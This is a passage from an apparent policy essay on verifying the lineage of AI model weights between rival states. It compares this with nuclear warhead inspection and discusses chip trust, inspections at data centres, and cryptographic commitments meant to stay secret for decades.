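James Fuller, a former director of nonproliferation programmes at a US national laboratory, told Princeton University that a workable zero-knowledge protocol would greatly help to verify warhead reductions. Glaser was more cautious and asked whether real hardware would be sensitive enough to detect meaningful violations. Glaser, Barak and Goldston write in *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier* that the protocol had yet to be demonstrated in practice. Sandia National Laboratories held a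 tabletop exercise on the protocol, which Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues (2015) describe in *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise*.

#### Where weights differ from warheads

Template comparison and lineage testing both check whether two secret objects match. Both depend on where the reference object came from, because even a perfect comparison is useless if the reference is the wrong one. In both, the inspector chooses at random what to test, so the owner cannot prepare only that part.

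In the warhead test, the owner holds both the reference and the warhead being inspected. It knows what the reference looks like, so it can preload the negative. But in a dispute over stolen weights, each side holds only one model, so neither could prepare the negative of the other's. The warhead test is closer to the case of a developer proving that its new model descends from its own earlier one.

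A larger difference from warhead inspection is that weights can be copied. An inspector who watches the owner dismantle a warhead knows that there is one fewer, but learns almost nothing from watching a laboratory delete a weight file, because there may be another copy elsewhere. Lineage tests can establish that two files are related, but not that a state no longer has a file. Leaking the weights is also worse than leaking a warhead's neutron image, because whoever obtains the weights can run the model the same day, without having to acquire material and build a weapon.

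Digital files do have some advantages. A laboratory can commit to every bit of a model years before an inspection, which nobody can do with a metal object. The parties can also repeat a comparison without random variation or wear.

### Whose chips and whose code

American companies make the enclaves that most researchers have tested. China would have good reason to distrust an attestation signed by Intel, AMD or Nvidia, and the US would have as much reason to distrust one from Huawei. A neutral country could host the machine that runs the test but probably couldn't make its processor.

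If the test required matching results from two machines, one built with each side's chips, each side's hardware would have access to both models. Physical inspection would also be only a partial safeguard against rigged chips. If the host supplied ten processors and the visitor picked one at random for the test, a single rigged chip would be used only 10% of the time. The visitor could take the other nine home to examine, but might miss a well-hidden flaw in a modern processor, and the host could have rigged all ten.

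Joint computation on sketches is therefore more attractive for states than for companies. Each side runs its half on its own chips, with software it wrote from a public specification, so neither has to trust the other's equipment for secrecy. They could first test the two programs on public models with known histories to check that they work together and give the right answers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposal for verifying how states use AI chips follows the same principle.

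The weak point of the test is its input. Both sides would have to accept the mathematics and software behind the proofs that each sketch was computed from the committed weights.

### Secret models with no public service

Inference proofs work only if outsiders have responses to check. A military or intelligence agency may run its model on a closed network, where a substituted model would be very hard to detect.

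Inspectors could borrow the practice of picking the reference warhead from a deployed missile. At a declared data centre, they would choose running machines at random, have the weights in memory hashed on the spot, and compare the hashes with the registered commitments. The host would have to let them verify the hashing program, which again raises the question of whose code to trust. The weights in memory may also be split across many chips and rounded, so the host would have to commit to each version in that form.

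Inspectors visiting declared sites wouldn't find a model at an undeclared one. Defectors or records of chip purchases and electricity use might reveal such a site. Gathering this evidence is ordinary intelligence work, and the lineage test would only help to interpret the findings.

### Secrets that have to last for decades

A commercial model may lose most of its value in a few years, but a state may want to hide what its military models could do, or where they came from, for much longer. A rival can record encrypted messages today and read them later if someone breaks the encryption.

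That risk became more concrete in December 2026. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods, so outsiders cannot tell from the statement which lineage protocols are affected. The companies say the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. NIST's post-quantum standards rely on different mathematics and are unaffected.

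New cryptographic schemes can fail too. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The attack affected no production systems.

#### Commitments that stay hiding

A commitment has to stay binding until the last dispute about it is over, but it has to stay hiding for as long as the weights are secret. No commitment can be both unconditionally binding and unconditionally hiding. A cheat with unlimited computing power can find a second secret that fits the published value unless only one secret fits, in which case a snoop with the same power can find that one.

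States should therefore choose commitments that hide unconditionally. The classic example is the Pedersen commitment. To commit to a number *m*, the owner picks a random number *r* and publishes *g*^m × *h*^r, keeping only the remainder after division by a fixed prime. With *g* = 2, *h* = 3 and the prime 23:

- *m* = 3 and *r* = 4 give 8 × 81 = 648, which leaves a remainder of 4.
- *m* = 5 and *r* = 1 give 32 × 3 = 96, which also leaves a remainder of 4.

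Each possible secret from 0 to 10 fits the published 4 with exactly one *r* in the same range, so no future computer can work out which one the owner chose. But an owner with a powerful computer can cheat. Someone who discovers that 2⁸ = 256 leaves a remainder of 3 can replace *h* with *g*⁸ and easily find other pairs that match the published 4. Real systems use numbers so large that this should be infeasible without a large quantum computer, and the weights would stay secret even from someone who had one.

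A hash commitment also keeps the weights hidden even if its hash function is broken, provided the owner adds enough randomness. A trillion weights take up 16 trillion bits, so a 256-bit hash is far too short to reveal them. It might still let a rival confirm a guess, such as that the model is a particular open-weight one. Hashing the weights together with 512 random bits prevents this because, if the hash function behaves like a random one, about 2²⁵⁶ choices of those bits make any given guess match the published hash.

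An owner can protect the binding property by publishing both a Pedersen commitment and a hash commitment to the same weights, since a forger would have to break both. If one scheme begins to look weak, the owner can make a new commitment and, while the old one is still sound, prove that both cover the same weights.

Anyone who records an encrypted weight file in transit and later breaks the encryption gets the whole model. In the enclave procedure, each owner sends such a file, along with a key encrypted for the enclave. States could encrypt that key with an older and a newer method combined, so that an attacker would have to break both. It would be safer still for each state's officials to carry the file to the site on a disk and take it home afterwards, because there would then be no transmission to record.

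Joint computation exposes much less. Additive shares hide their contents unconditionally, but two parties who generate their own multiplication triples usually rely on encryption to generate them. A rival who recorded that exchange and broke the encryption decades later could recover the masks, and then the other side's inputs. If those inputs were sketches of the weights, the rival could use them to confirm a guess about the model's ancestry but not to rebuild the weights.
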